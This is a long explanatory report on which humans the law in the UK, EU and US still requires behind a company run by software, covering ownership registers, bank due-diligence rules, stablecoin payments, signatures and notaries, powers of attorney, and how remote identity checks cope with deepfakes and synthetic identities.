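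Suppose a memberless Delaware LLC owned a map company in the UK or Germany. The LLC would report nobody to FinCEN. The UK company would look for an individual with a majority stake in the LLC and find none. Unless somebody had significant influence or control in another way, the company could truthfully state that it had no registrable person. Its entry in the companies register would show a verified human director and no human owner.

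A German company in the same position would have to explain to the register why it had no beneficial owner and give the details of its managing director, who must be human. If two LLCs owned each other, multiplying the shares would go round in a circle without reaching a person, so the same requirements would apply. Officials would at least learn from the explanation that the structure was unusual, which they might not learn from a standard UK statement.

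The EU fallback depends on the company having a human manager. It defines senior managing officials as natural persons who are executive members of the management body or who are responsible for day-to-day management. If software handled day-to-day management and another company held the only management post, the definition might fit nobody. The regulation has no rule for what the company should report then, although a register could treat the human who acts for the corporate manager as the responsible official.

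European law's treatment of foundations is a better model for companies without owners. Foundations have no shareholders, so the regulation counts their founders, board members and beneficiaries as beneficial owners, along with anyone else who controls them. If lawmakers applied the same rule to memberless companies, a founder who withdrew would remain on the register. That would remove some of the anonymity that LoPucki fears without requiring anyone to decide whether software can control a company.

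The table assumes that each company was formed in the place whose register appears at the top of the column, and that nobody controls it by other means.

| Company run by software | UK register | EU registers from July 2027 | US federal register |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human owner | The owner and at least one human director | The owner | No report |
| Four humans with 25% each | No registrable person; at least one human director | All four owners | No report |
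| Owned by a memberless Delaware LLC | No registrable person; at least one human director | No beneficial owner, with reasons; details of any human senior managers | No report |

The UK and EU rules set no limit on how many companies one person may own. The same person can also be both owner and director, so having to name an owner doesn't necessarily increase the number of people an AI-run business needs.

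## Which humans must a bank identify before it opens a business account?

The map seller does not have to report an owner to FinCEN, because Treasury has exempted every company formed in the US. Its bank must still find out who owns and runs it. Apart from the tax form, federal law now requires someone to look for a human behind a small American company mainly when the company opens a bank account.

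Since October 2003, the federal customer identification rule has required banks to identify the customer itself, which here is the company. A second federal rule, on customer due diligence, has also covered the people behind the company since May 2018. Before then, according to FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), banks didn't have to know who owned their corporate customers, and criminals could use the financial system anonymously.

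### The tax number and the company's papers

A bank will normally want the company's tax number. The rule that the responsible party behind that number must be human is fairly recent. The IRS has asked for a responsible party since 2010 but at first accepted another company in the role, according to an article on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' commentary.

The check on the responsible party is weakest for founders abroad. Under IRS staff instructions, a foreign individual doesn't need a US taxpayer number to be the responsible party, and the applicant can write "foreign" or "N/A" in the space for it. The IRS then has no taxpayer number to check the name against. Somebody else may file the online application, but according to the State of Connecticut, the filer must keep a complete paper copy signed by the responsible party and a signed authorisation. A human would therefore still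 have to sign the copy if software filled in the map seller's form.

The bank must also obtain the company's name, tax number and a physical location, such as its main place of business, under eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the online text of the 2003 rule. A company that has applied for a tax number but not received it can still open an account if the bank confirms that the application was filed and gets the number within a reasonable time.

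To verify these details, the bank may check documents showing that the company exists, such as certified articles of incorporation or a business licence. It may also check them against a public database or check references with another bank. Its procedures must let it form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer, and it must check the customer against government lists of known or suspected terrorists. None of this requires the bank to identify a human, because the customer is the company, which the rule treats as a legal person.

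### Owners and the control person

The due diligence rule fills that gap. eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* gives "beneficial owner" two meanings, and the bank must apply both:

- each individual, "if any", who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of the company
- a single individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct it

A bank must identify between one and five people, made up of one control person and up to four owners, since at most four people can own 25% each. The words "if any" apply only to owners, so a company with seven equal shareholders has no owner to report but must still name a control person. The same person can be both an owner and the control person, as the map seller's founder would be.

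FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs*, reissued in May 2026, describe the control person as a high-level official who is responsible for how the organisation is run and has access to a range of information about its daily operations. An owner who lets software make the ordinary decisions, but reads its reports and can overrule it, plausibly fits this description. A registered agent does not, nor does a communications contact who only passes on letters. The FAQs also rule out "nominees" and "straw men" as beneficial owners. The rule counts the control person as a beneficial owner, so the ban should cover control persons too.

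FinCEN calculates indirect ownership by multiplying and adding percentages, as EU registers will, but its ownership test doesn't treat someone who controls an intermediate company differently. Ben, who owns 51% of a company with a 40% stake in the map seller, would be a beneficial owner in the UK and the EU. Under FinCEN's method he owns only 20.4% of the map seller, so an American bank doesn't have to identify him unless he is also the control person.

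For each person, the bank collects a name, date of birth, address and identification number. It must verify the person's identity, but the person doesn't have to visit a branch or speak to the bank. The bank can accept a photocopy of the person's driving licence from whoever opens the account, although the older rule doesn't allow photocopies for customers who are individuals. How well these remote checks detect a person who doesn't exist is a separate problem.

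As with the UK register, verifying a person's identity doesn't prove that they own or control the company. National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* attributes this distinction to FinCEN. The bank doesn't have to investigate the ownership structure. It may rely on what the company's representative tells it, unless it knows of facts that reasonably cast doubt on the answer. A bank with no reason for suspicion can therefore accept a straw man in good faith, despite the ban.

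### People who only act for the company

A signatory is someone a company authorises to operate its account, for example by signing cheques or approving transfers. In 2002 regulators proposed that banks verify the identity of every signatory. According to FinCEN's *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions* (2003), the regulators received about 500 comments on the proposed rules, and this requirement was among those that particularly worried commenters.

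The rule now in force is much milder and requires a bank to have procedures for looking at signatories only when it can't verify the company through documents or other sources. Similarly, under FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements*, if someone with a power of attorney opens an account for a competent adult, the customer is the adult named on the account, and the person who opened it is "merely an agent".

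The due diligence rule requires the individual who opens the account on the business's behalf to certify, to the best of their knowledge, that the information about the beneficial owners is accurate. This can be an employee with no shares and no authority over the business, but it can't be software, since the rule requires an individual. Once the account is open, neither rule requires a human to approve each payment. The founder could certify the form and then let software pay the printer.

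UK and EU rules for identifying these agents are stricter. Under the UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017, a bank must identify anyone who purports to act for the company, verify their identity and check that they have authority. The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation of 2024 also requires banks to identify these people and verify their identity. In both systems, unlike in the US, a manager's identity usually matters only when the bank can't find an owner.

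| Person | US | UK | EU from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 25% or more | More than 25% | 25% or more |
| Manager, if the bank finds an owner | One control person, verified | Names of directors and senior managers | Names of legal representatives |
| Manager, if it finds no owner | One control person, verified | The senior person who manages the company | Every senior managing official |
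| Person acting for the company | Must certify the owners; signatories checked only if the company can't otherwise be verified | Identified and verified | Identified and verified |

Suppose four friends each own a quarter of the map seller, a hired manager runs it, and a bookkeeper opens the account. An American bank must verify the four friends and the manager. A bank under the EU regulation must verify the four friends and the bookkeeper. A UK bank might verify only the manager and the bookkeeper, since no friend owns more than 25%. If the founder owns the business, runs it and opens the account, a bank under any of the three systems can verify the founder alone.

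### Three applications

The map seller's human founder currently owns 100% of the company and is also the responsible party on the tax form, the control person and the individual who certifies the information. The application goes through unless the bank can't verify the founder or the company. In that case, the bank would stop the application under its own procedures for failed verification, which both rules require.

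Suppose the founder wholly owns a holding company, which wholly owns a second company, which wholly owns the map seller. The founder still indirectly owns 100% of the map seller, so the bank must have the founder's name, not just the holding company's. If the map seller's manager is also a company, the bank must identify an individual behind it. FinCEN says this expressly for investment funds, and the same should hold for an LLC because the rule defines a control person as an individual.

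Some ownership chains lawfully end without a human owner. If a trust owns 25% or more of the company, the trustee counts as the beneficial owner, even if the trustee is a law firm or another company. The bank also doesn't have to identify anyone for shares held by certain regulated or listed companies. In these cases the application can proceed with only the control person, but it would stop if the company's representative could not name anyone who runs the business.

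The third company is Bayern's LLC with no members. Its lack of owners doesn't stop the application, because the ownership test requires it to name individual owners only "if any" exist. Nonprofit corporations, which have no owners in the ordinary sense, routinely open accounts. The rule exempts them from the ownership test, but they still have to name a control person. NCUA's *Beneficial Ownership Requirements*, a guide for the examiners of US credit unions, states that every legal entity must list one individual.

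So the memberless LLC's application fails under paragraph (d)(2) of the due diligence rule if software makes all the decisions and no human has significant responsibility for the business. The same is true of two LLCs that own each other. A company that didn't already have a tax number would probably have failed earlier, because it would have had no responsible party to name when applying for one.

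The business could comply with the rule by appointing a human manager with real responsibility, who need not own any of it. But that person could then direct the business, which would defeat part of the purpose of Bayern's design. A manager in name only wouldn't meet FinCEN's description of the role, though the bank might not find out.

### After the account opens

The harder case is a founder who opens the account and later withdraws from the business. Until 2026, the bank had to identify the beneficial owners again whenever the company opened another account. Banks had long objected. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, complained that some customers open several accounts on the same day and that reconfirming their owners each time brought too little benefit to justify the work.

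FinCEN accepted the argument on February 13, 2026. A bank may now check only when a company opens its first account, when the bank later learns facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and when its own risk procedures call for a new check. In that last case, the bank can rely on its old information if the customer confirms, even verbally, that it is still accurate. Banks may also keep the old practice.

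The relief makes sense for a large company that opens accounts every week. For an LLC whose founder has left, it removes a fixed point at which the bank would have noticed the departure. FinCEN also says that a bank doesn't have to update its ownership records just because it conducts a routine review. It must update them when ordinary monitoring turns up something relevant to the customer's risk, such as a possible change of owner. An account could therefore stay open after the only human connected with it has left. But if the bank did ask for confirmation, nobody could truthfully give it, and the bank would have to identify a control person again.

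FinCEN proposed on November 17, 2026 to make the relief permanent. The proposal isn't in force, and comments are due by January 19, 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026). The proposal would keep the current tests for owners and control persons. Banks could no longer accept an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number, which the IRS issues to people who can't get a Social Security number, as a beneficial owner's identifying number. A foreign owner could still give a passport number. The proposal would also let banks ask about a beneficial owner's immigration status and permission to work where risk indicators or supervisory concerns justify it. Crowell & Moring warns that these questions could lead to discrimination claims.

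According to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026), a bank could also get the owners' details from a third party if the customer certifies them. This might catch a careless error, but it does little about a false name if the third party's data also came from the company.

In a press release, the FDIC (2026), one of the main US bank supervisors, welcomed the proposal because it would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats. Whether they do so depends on how they monitor accounts. A bank must understand the purpose of each customer's account, use it to build a risk profile and watch for suspicious transactions. If the map seller said it would receive small payments from tourists and then began sending large sums abroad at night, the bank should ask why, and it will probably want a human to answer. Monitoring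 is a better way than a form to discover that nobody is in charge, but banks monitor for suspicious payments, and a program that runs a business properly may never make one.

Andres Knobel, a researcher at the Tax Justice Network, proposes a firmer rule in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025). Every company would need at least one human who is liable for it, and someone would check this when the company is formed and whenever its ownership changes. The human might have to live in the country, and a licensed professional might have to confirm that they exist. Knobel would suspend remote company formation until there is a reliable way to tell real video from AI-made video. He calls the article exploratory and says companies without humans may already exist and that perhaps nobody is checking.

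American banks already have a version of this minimum in the control-person test. They lack Knobel's second checkpoint, which would catch a founder who leaves. Suspending all remote formation seems disproportionate because it would burden every honest founder to stop a kind of company that nobody has yet counted. A personal visit would also confirm that a human exists without showing that the human can control the software.

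### When a bank says no

Neither rule entitles a company to an account. The identification rule requires banks to have procedures that set out when to refuse to open an account, what a customer may do with an account while checks continue, and when to close it after verification has failed. The procedures should also cover when to file a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to the government. UK law directly forbids a bank from opening an account if it can't complete its checks.

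A bank may also ask for more than the rules require, such as the names of smaller shareholders or of several managers, and presumably it could insist that a human approve large transfers. This discretion may matter more to an AI-run business than the legal minimum. A bank can decline the map seller because software runs the business, even though its founder has passed every test. A business that loses its only account may be unable to pay its suppliers the next day.

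On June 2, 2026, the Federal Reserve removed one justification for caution from its *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to Customer Identification Program Rules* (2005) by deleting references to reputational risk, the danger that a customer will embarrass the bank. The revision doesn't require banks to accept anyone they can't identify.

A bank can use one identity check for many companies. If the control person already has a personal account there, the bank can reuse its records once the company's representative confirms them. It can also rely on checks by another federally regulated institution, under certain conditions. Neither rule limits how many companies one person may control, so the same founder could be the control person for a thousand AI-run businesses. A bank might well decide on its own to treat the thousandth application as a warning sign.

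### Payment firms and credit

The map seller needs a way to take card payments on its website. The due diligence rule covers banks, credit unions, mutual funds, and brokers and dealers in securities and commodities. It doesn't cover payment firms, so it doesn't require them to identify a control person.

Many payment firms must still run their own anti-money-laundering programmes because they are money services businesses, a legal category that includes firms which transmit money for others. Venable's *Federal Regulators Propose Major Reforms to AML Requirements* (2026) reports that an April proposal would keep that duty and require each programme to have a compliance officer based in the US. An AI-run business that became a payment firm would therefore need a human in one more role, although the founder might fill it.

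A payment firm usually asks a business customer to identify an owner or representative anyway, because it depends on banks to move the money, and those banks have their own reasons to care who its customers are. The customer's takings also normally go to a bank account whose holder has already named a control person.

A few kinds of bank credit are also exempt from the beneficial-owner check, including store credit of up to $50,000 for buying a retailer's own goods and equipment loans where the bank pays the vendor directly. The map seller could perhaps finance a printing press with an equipment loan without naming its founder as owner. The equipment exemption doesn't cover an account through which the company can pay other people. The bank would still have to identify the company, and a lender may want a human to guarantee the debt of a firm with no track record.

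### What a self-held wallet can do without a name

A self-held crypto wallet stores the secret keys that let its holder move digital tokens on a blockchain. Software can create these keys. No bank or other firm opens an account, so no one applies an identification rule. The map seller's software could receive tokens from a customer and spend them without any human giving a name.

Regulators drew a similar line in 2003, when they decided that cashing a cheque, sending a wire transfer or buying a money order didn't create an "account", because no formal banking relationship followed. FinCEN noted that other rules already required identity checks for many such transactions of $3,000 or more. A payment between two self-held crypto wallets involves no institution that could apply even those rules.

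Identity checks may still apply when stablecoins are issued or redeemed. A stablecoin is a token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, and its issuer can exchange it for dollars. The US GENIUS Act directs regulators to treat permitted issuers as financial institutions. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a joint proposal from June with comments due by August 21, would require these issuers to run customer identification programmes. Under the proposal, the map seller would have to identify itself if it bought or redeemed stablecoins directly with the issuer.

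By the logic of the bank rule, a business that only receives stablecoins from its customers isn't the issuer's customer, because it has opened no account with the issuer. The issuer must still be able to freeze the business's tokens when a lawful order requires it. A holder who wanted frozen tokens back would presumably have to come forward.

Exchanges are the usual place to turn tokens into dollars. In the US they are generally money services businesses, so they must have anti-money-laundering programmes and will ask who the customer is. The dollars then go to a bank account, where the control-person test applies if it hasn't already.

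Before any of that, the business can spend tokens with any seller that accepts them, perhaps on computing time, website hosting, data, software and freelance design. An ordinary supplier has no duty to identify the humans behind a corporate customer, so a printer could accept stablecoins from the map seller and know only the company's name. But a supplier that offers credit may want a guarantor, and many landlords, carriers and employees expect to be paid in dollars. A shop that sells digital maps could operate for a long time without using an exchange, though it would probably need dollars fairly soon if it printed and posted them.

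A business owes taxes even if it never holds dollars. By default, the US taxes a single-owner LLC through its owner, so the founder must report the map seller's profits on their own return. A company with no members has no owner to tax this way. If it chose to be taxed as a corporation, it would need a tax number and therefore a responsible party. A business that files nothing may avoid naming anyone for a while, but it is breaking the law, and the blockchain permanently records its payments.

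## Which documents still need a human signature or a notary?

When the map seller's software pays a printing company in stablecoins, it also makes a contract, possibly with the company's own software. In the US, that contract can be valid even though no human agreed to it at the time.

### Contracts that no human has read

Section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for the states, allows computer programs to form contracts. New York is the only state that has not adopted the act, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act uses "electronic agent" for a program that starts or answers transactions without a human reviewing each one. Minnesota's version, published in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, lets two such programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what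 they did. A person can also contract with a program. For example, a tourist can buy from a map seller's program by pressing a button that the tourist has reason to know will complete the order. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms.

The federal E-SIGN Act also applies in New York when a deal affects interstate or foreign commerce. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2011), a court can't reject a contract solely because electronic agents helped form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. That person can be a company, so even an LLC with no members could be bound by orders its software places.

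The official comments to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* describe a program as a tool, so the intention needed for an agreement comes from whoever programs and uses it rather than from the program itself. The comments also discuss programs that might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and leave courts free to treat those as electronic agents too.

It is harder to say whose intention counts when something goes wrong. In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the deals and argued that they rested on a mistake. The Court of Appeal looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when he wrote its trading software, and ruled against the exchange. But those programs always gave the same output for the same input.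 If an AI system negotiated a price that its owner could not have predicted, the owner's state of mind months earlier would be a much poorer guide.

Agency law offers a second way to test whether a deal binds the company. An agent has actual authority when the company has permitted the act, for instance in its operating agreement. An agent has apparent authority when the company's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe it has permitted the act. Strictly, US law treats software as an instrument, not an agent, but courts can apply the same ideas.

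Suppose the founder limits the software to $2,000 per order, and it orders $20,000 worth of paper. The printer could probably enforce the contract if the map seller had paid for similar orders before and the printer didn't know about the limit. The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, a lawyer's newsletter, expects the same result for an AIC whose compliance software fails to stop an unauthorised deal. A spending limit therefore protects the owner better if suppliers know about it.

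### What the electronic rules leave alone

The E-SIGN Act removes requirements for paper and ink but preserves other legal duties. If a statute requires a particular human to sign, that human must still do so, though the signature can be electronic. For example, an authorised officer must sign a corporation's federal income tax return under penalty of perjury, even if software prepares and sends it.

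The Act also excludes some documents, including wills, adoption and divorce papers, court documents, and certain notices about evictions and dangerous products. Few of these exclusions would affect a map shop. Documents that must be notarized matter more, because the parties still need a notary, even though the notary may sign and seal electronically.

### Signatures for humans, seals for companies

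The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually known as eIDAS, defines a signatory as "a natural person who creates an electronic signature". A company uses an electronic seal instead.

Electronic signatures and electronic seals can use the same cryptography, and both can reveal whether anyone has altered a document. A signature commits a human to the contents, while a seal shows which company issued the document. A qualified signature, the strongest kind, requires a secure signing device and a certificate from a supervised provider that has checked the signatory's identity. It has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature throughout the EU. A qualified seal creates only a presumption that the document is intact and came from the company named.

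Software can apply an electronic seal to thousands of invoices overnight without anyone reviewing them, but a seal isn't enough where the law requires a handwritten signature or its equivalent. For example, if a company in Germany hires a packer until Christmas, the end date must be in writing, with either a handwritten or a qualified electronic signature. If the software only sealed the contract, the end date would be invalid and the packer would have a permanent job.

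Most contracts in Europe and the US need no particular form, so the map company could sell maps and order paper without a signature or seal. The eIDAS definition restricts software only where another law requires a signature.

An owner might try to get around the distinction by giving the software their own signing credentials. This is risky because an advanced or qualified signature depends on a key that the signatory can keep under their "sole control", whereas a seal only requires the company to have control of the key. A founder who reads a batch of documents and approves them together is in a much stronger legal position than one who hands over the key and stops checking what is signed.

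The EU is also planning business wallets, digital tools that would let companies sign and seal documents and delegate authority to representatives. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification* reports that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in June 2026. That position would keep national procedural requirements in place, so a wallet wouldn't override a national rule requiring a human signature.

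### What a notary certifies

A notary is someone the state authorises to confirm certain facts about a document and its signers. Broadly, these are that the signers are who they claim to be, are capable of making a legally binding decision, and are acting of their own free will. How thoroughly the notary checks each of these depends on the country.

An American notary confirms the signer's identity and has the signer declare that they signed voluntarily, but normally doesn't give advice on the document or investigate the company behind it. Under the Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts, a model for the states, only "an individual" can make the declaration, and someone who signs for a company also declares that they have authority to do so.

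German notaries are trained lawyers who hold a public office. Under the Notarial Recording Act, they must establish what the parties want, explain the legal consequences and normally read the document aloud before anyone signs it. They should refuse to proceed if they are convinced that a party lacks legal capacity. This is the most thorough check so far on whether a human is real and willing. The IRS, by comparison, accepts a name and a number on a form. But a front director who understands the document and willingly signs it for pay could still satisfy a German notary.

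Forming a German GmbH requires this kind of meeting. Under Section 2 of the GmbH Act, a notary must record the articles of association (the company's founding document), and all the founders must sign them. The managing director must then apply to the commercial register with a notary-certified signature. A company may be the founder, but a human has to appear on its behalf. The map seller's founder avoided all of this because Delaware accepts a signed certificate without a notary.

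The rules for land are stricter still. Section 311b of the German Civil Code requires a notary to record any contract to buy or sell land. The parties must also declare the transfer while both are present before the notary, though each may send a representative. If the buyer is a company, German anti-money-laundering law requires the notary to obtain a coherent account of its ownership and control, and to refuse to record the purchase until it arrives. An LLC with no members would have to provide this account too. It also could not pay in stablecoins, because Germany has barred buyers from paying for land in cryptocurrency since April 2023.

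In the US, the seller of real estate signs the deed, and the county office that records it generally requires the seller to have acknowledged it before a notary. If the map seller bought a small warehouse, the notary might see only the warehouse's current owner, but a human would have to appear before a notary for the LLC when the map seller later sold it.

### From the notary's office to a video call

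Since August 2022, founders have been able to form a GmbH over a video call with a German notary. The process has four steps:

1. The founder logs in to a system run by the Federal Chamber of Notaries and proves their identity with a highly secure form of electronic ID.
2. The founder's phone reads the photograph stored on the chip of an identity card or passport, and the notary compares it with the face on the screen.
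3. The notary reads the document aloud and explains it, as in an ordinary meeting.
4. The founder and the notary add qualified electronic signatures.

The notary should refuse to use video if they can't be certain who a founder is or if they doubt the founder's legal capacity. In 2023 Germany extended the video procedure to most company formations where founders contribute assets instead of cash. The procedure doesn't cover contracts to sell land.

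German law had to change because a 2019 EU directive requires member states to let founders form certain companies entirely online. An authority may require someone to attend in person only to prevent people from misusing or altering an identity, or to check legal capacity or authority to represent a company. In both cases, it needs a reason to suspect a problem with that particular application. A registrar who thought deepfakes had made video calls unreliable in general couldn't call in every founder on that basis alone.

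In the US, Virginia began allowing remote notarization in 2012, and most states have since followed. Under the uniform law, a notary who doesn't know the signer can rely on a witness who does, or use at least two different types of identity check. Typically, software examines an image of the signer's identity document, and the signer answers questions drawn from credit files and public records. The notary sees and hears the signer over live video and must record the session.

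Germany's remote identity check is probably harder to fool, because it relies on a chip and a state-backed electronic ID, whereas an American notary may be looking at a picture of a driving licence. But fewer people can use the German system, since a founder from outside Europe may not have an electronic ID that it accepts and would then have to travel or send a representative.

### Newer EU rules for founders

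The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/25* (2025) extends official checks to company formation on paper or in person. Every member state must have an authority, court or notary, or a combination of these, examine a company's founding documents before registration. The examiner must confirm that the documents meet the legal requirements and that the founders have provided for the contributions they promised. States must also have rules for verifying applicants' identities when the procedure isn't fully online, and may add electronic identity checks of their own, including video checks that compare photographs. Member states have until July 31, 2027 to implement the directive, according to Linklaters' *Modernisation EU digital corporate law* (2025).

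The European Commission's *The 28th Regime Corporate Legal Framework* (March 2026) proposed a new type of company, the EU Inc., that founders could register in any member state. A founder who used the EU's standard articles of association would automatically satisfy any national requirement for notarial form. Registration would take at most 48 hours and cost no more than €100. Germany could still have notaries carry out the official check, including the check of applicants' legal capacity, but they would not have to read the articles aloud or explain them.

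The proposal would still require every director to be a natural person and at least one to live in the EU. The future directors must identify themselves electronically, sign the application, consent to the job and acknowledge its duties. The founding shareholders, which may be companies, must sign the articles using "trust services". That term covers both signatures and seals, so a founding company might argue that its seal is enough. Even then, the new company couldn't register until a human director had signed the application.

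Under the proposal, an AI translation tool approved by the member state could replace the human translator in cases where an authority can still demand a certified translation.

The European Commission would keep the two grounds for demanding physical presence. The member states agreed their position on October 23, 2026, and want more safeguards. They kept the 48-hour limit for standard articles, excluding weekends and holidays, but added stricter registration checks, according to *EU-Inc* (2026) by the Austrian law firm Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners. The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to unified corporate rules, but anti-crime safeguards remain key* reports that states could also refuse to register a company on grounds linked to money laundering or other crime. The European Parliament had not adopted a position by mid-November. If the member states' version of the regulation passes, they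 will have 21 months to implement it.

A fast procedure can still be reliable. A registrar can verify an electronic ID in seconds, and a tired notary reading standard articles aloud may add little. But without the notary, the founder loses a lawyer who asks whether they understand what they are signing. That matters most for people whom an owner pays to lend their names, since some may not realise what they are taking on.

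### One signature for many acts

A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorises another to act for them. The map seller's founder could sign one on the company's behalf, allowing a filing firm to sign leases, register branches and form subsidiaries for years without asking the founder to sign again. The firm's staff might use software to prepare every document, but the founder couldn't grant the power to the software itself, because the representative has to be a person.

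Directive 2025/25 creates a standard digital power of attorney for companies that form subsidiaries, open branches or merge in other member states. A court, notary or other competent authority must verify the identity, legal capacity and authority of the human who grants it for the company. Other member states must then accept it as evidence that the representative may act for the company. The directive doesn't require the same check on the representative. In *The European Digital Power of Attorney*, Alfaro Águila-Real criticises the EU for not weighing the measure's costs and benefits.

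An EU Inc. could use the same document to appoint an "electronic filing agent", who would sign documents and submit forms through a central EU website. The website would check the power of attorney automatically. Many filings could therefore rely on a single verification of one human, without any official discussing them with anyone.

Some national laws require a power of attorney to take a particular form. A representative can sign a GmbH's articles only with a power of attorney that a notary has recorded or certified, so someone still has to see a notary, though one power of attorney can cover several companies. In England, a power of attorney must be a deed, a formal document that an individual signs in front of a witness. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in 2019 that the witness must be physically present, so a video link isn't enough.

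German law also limits what a representative may do. A business can grant a *Prokura*, a registered power that covers almost everything involved in running a business. But its holder must be a human, can't transfer it, and can't sell the business's land without express permission. Representatives also generally can't sign for both sides of a contract unless the principal allows it, which could affect an owner who uses one representative for a group of companies that trade with each other.

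Some acts are too personal to delegate. A witness can't send someone else to testify to what the witness knows, and a Delaware director can't vote by proxy. The looser EU Inc. proposal would let directors delegate any of their powers, but only to "individuals", who would take on the directors' legal obligations when exercising those powers. Directors could therefore use software as a tool but couldn't delegate their powers to it.

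| Document | Who signs? | Is a notary necessary? | Can a representative sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online order in the US | Nobody has to | No | Software is enough |
| Delaware certificate of formation | An authorised person, possibly a company | No | Yes |
| US deed to land | A human for the seller | Generally, to record it; remotely in most states | Yes, usually with a notarized power |
| German GmbH's articles | Each founder, or a human acting for it | Yes, by video if the founders wish | Yes, with a power recorded or certified by a notary |
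| German land sale | A human for each side | Yes, in person | Yes |
| EU Inc.'s standard articles, as proposed | Each founding shareholder | No, unless the state uses notaries for its official check | Yes, for a founding company |

A company's power of attorney also normally continues after the director who signed it leaves, because it belongs to the company. An American's personal power of attorney, by contrast, ends when they die. If the founder of an LLC appointed a filing firm and then withdrew, the firm might keep signing for a company with nobody left to cancel its authority.

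Directive 2025/25 requires EU member states to have a procedure for checking doubtful companies. Its preamble lists the lack of a functioning board and a large number of companies at one address as possible warning signs. The company gets a chance to explain itself, and the register can strike it off as a last resort.

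## How well do remote identity checks detect people who do not exist?

A register can strike off a doubtful company only after somebody has formed it. Checking the human who applies is the earlier safeguard, and this increasingly happens through remote onboarding, which means registering a person or opening an account online without meeting in person. The UK's company register, German notaries on video calls and many banks now check identity using images of the applicant's face and identity document.

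AI can produce false identity documents and deepfakes, which are images, videos or voices made or altered to pass as a real person. Government tests suggest that the best remote checks stop nearly all the false faces and documents that testers show them, but many competing products let through far more. There is much less evidence about how often criminals succeed outside the laboratory, and the main tests used ordinary volunteers, not company directors.

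### What each part of a check proves

A full remote check has up to four parts. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the first three, and a bank may add the fourth.

1. **Document image.** The applicant photographs a passport or driving licence, and software looks for signs of forgery. A pass shows that the document looks genuine.
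2. **Face match.** Software compares a selfie with the photograph on the document. A pass shows that both pictures probably show the same person.
3. **Liveness check.** Software tests whether the face in front of the camera belongs to a living person who is present. An active check asks the applicant to do something, such as blink or turn their head. A passive check analyses the picture without asking for anything.
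4. **Database lookup.** The bank compares the applicant's name, date of birth and identity number with outside records. A pass shows that a record with those details exists.

If the map seller's founder applies honestly, all four parts match the same human. None of them tests whether the applicant understands what a director does or shows who will control the company afterwards.

### Four ways a check can fail

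Someone using a stolen identity presents a real person's details. The document and the database record may both be genuine, so detecting the thief depends on the face match.

A synthetic identity combines real and invented details and belongs to no real person. In an alert to banks, FinCEN (2024) described criminals who combined AI-generated images with stolen or entirely fake personal details to create such identities. The identity document may be a counterfeit or an altered genuine document. The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), an industry standard, defines the two separately.

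Liveness checks offer limited protection against synthetic identities because they test only whether a living human is present. A real person using an invented name can pass, and only the document check and the database lookup can then reveal that the named person doesn't exist.

The other two failures concern how a face reaches the software. In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a false face, such as a printed photograph or a mask. In an injection attack, someone feeds a false image or video directly into the software, bypassing the camera. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, explains that injection attacks need their own defences because an injected image may lack the traces of a printer, screen or camera that a physical fake leaves. The software therefore has to look for inconsistencies in the content itself.

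European standards have begun to treat injection separately. According to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), the standard for firms that verify people for services such as qualified electronic signatures now requires independent testing against injected video. The paper also explores whether a phone's motion sensors could help distinguish a genuine selfie from a false one. Its experiments used controlled substitutes for attacks, so they don't show how well this would work against real injected video.

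| Failure | Does the named person exist? | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen identity | Yes | Face match |
| Synthetic identity | No | Document check and database lookup |
| False face shown to the camera | Possibly | Liveness check |
| False video fed into the software | Possibly | Checks on where the video came from |

One application can involve more than one of these failures. For example, a criminal might combine a stolen identity with a false face that resembles the victim's.

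### What the US government's tests found

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run two rounds of tests on commercial products. *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update, describes the first. Testers gave 12 document-checking systems 1,000 genuine state identity cards and 1,000 fakes, but DHS didn't release the detailed results. For the liveness tests, DHS recruited 660 people and carried out more than 1,200 presentation attacks on 21 systems. Four systems stopped every attack. When testers used screens and printouts, the median system was wrong 2% of the time and the worst was wrong 88% of the time.

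DHS then ran a second round, the Remote Identity Validation Rally. Document checks did worst, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Five of the seven systems accepted too many fakes, and four rejected too many genuine documents. One system rejected more than 97% of the genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of the fakes, so it was more likely to accept a fake than a genuine driving licence.

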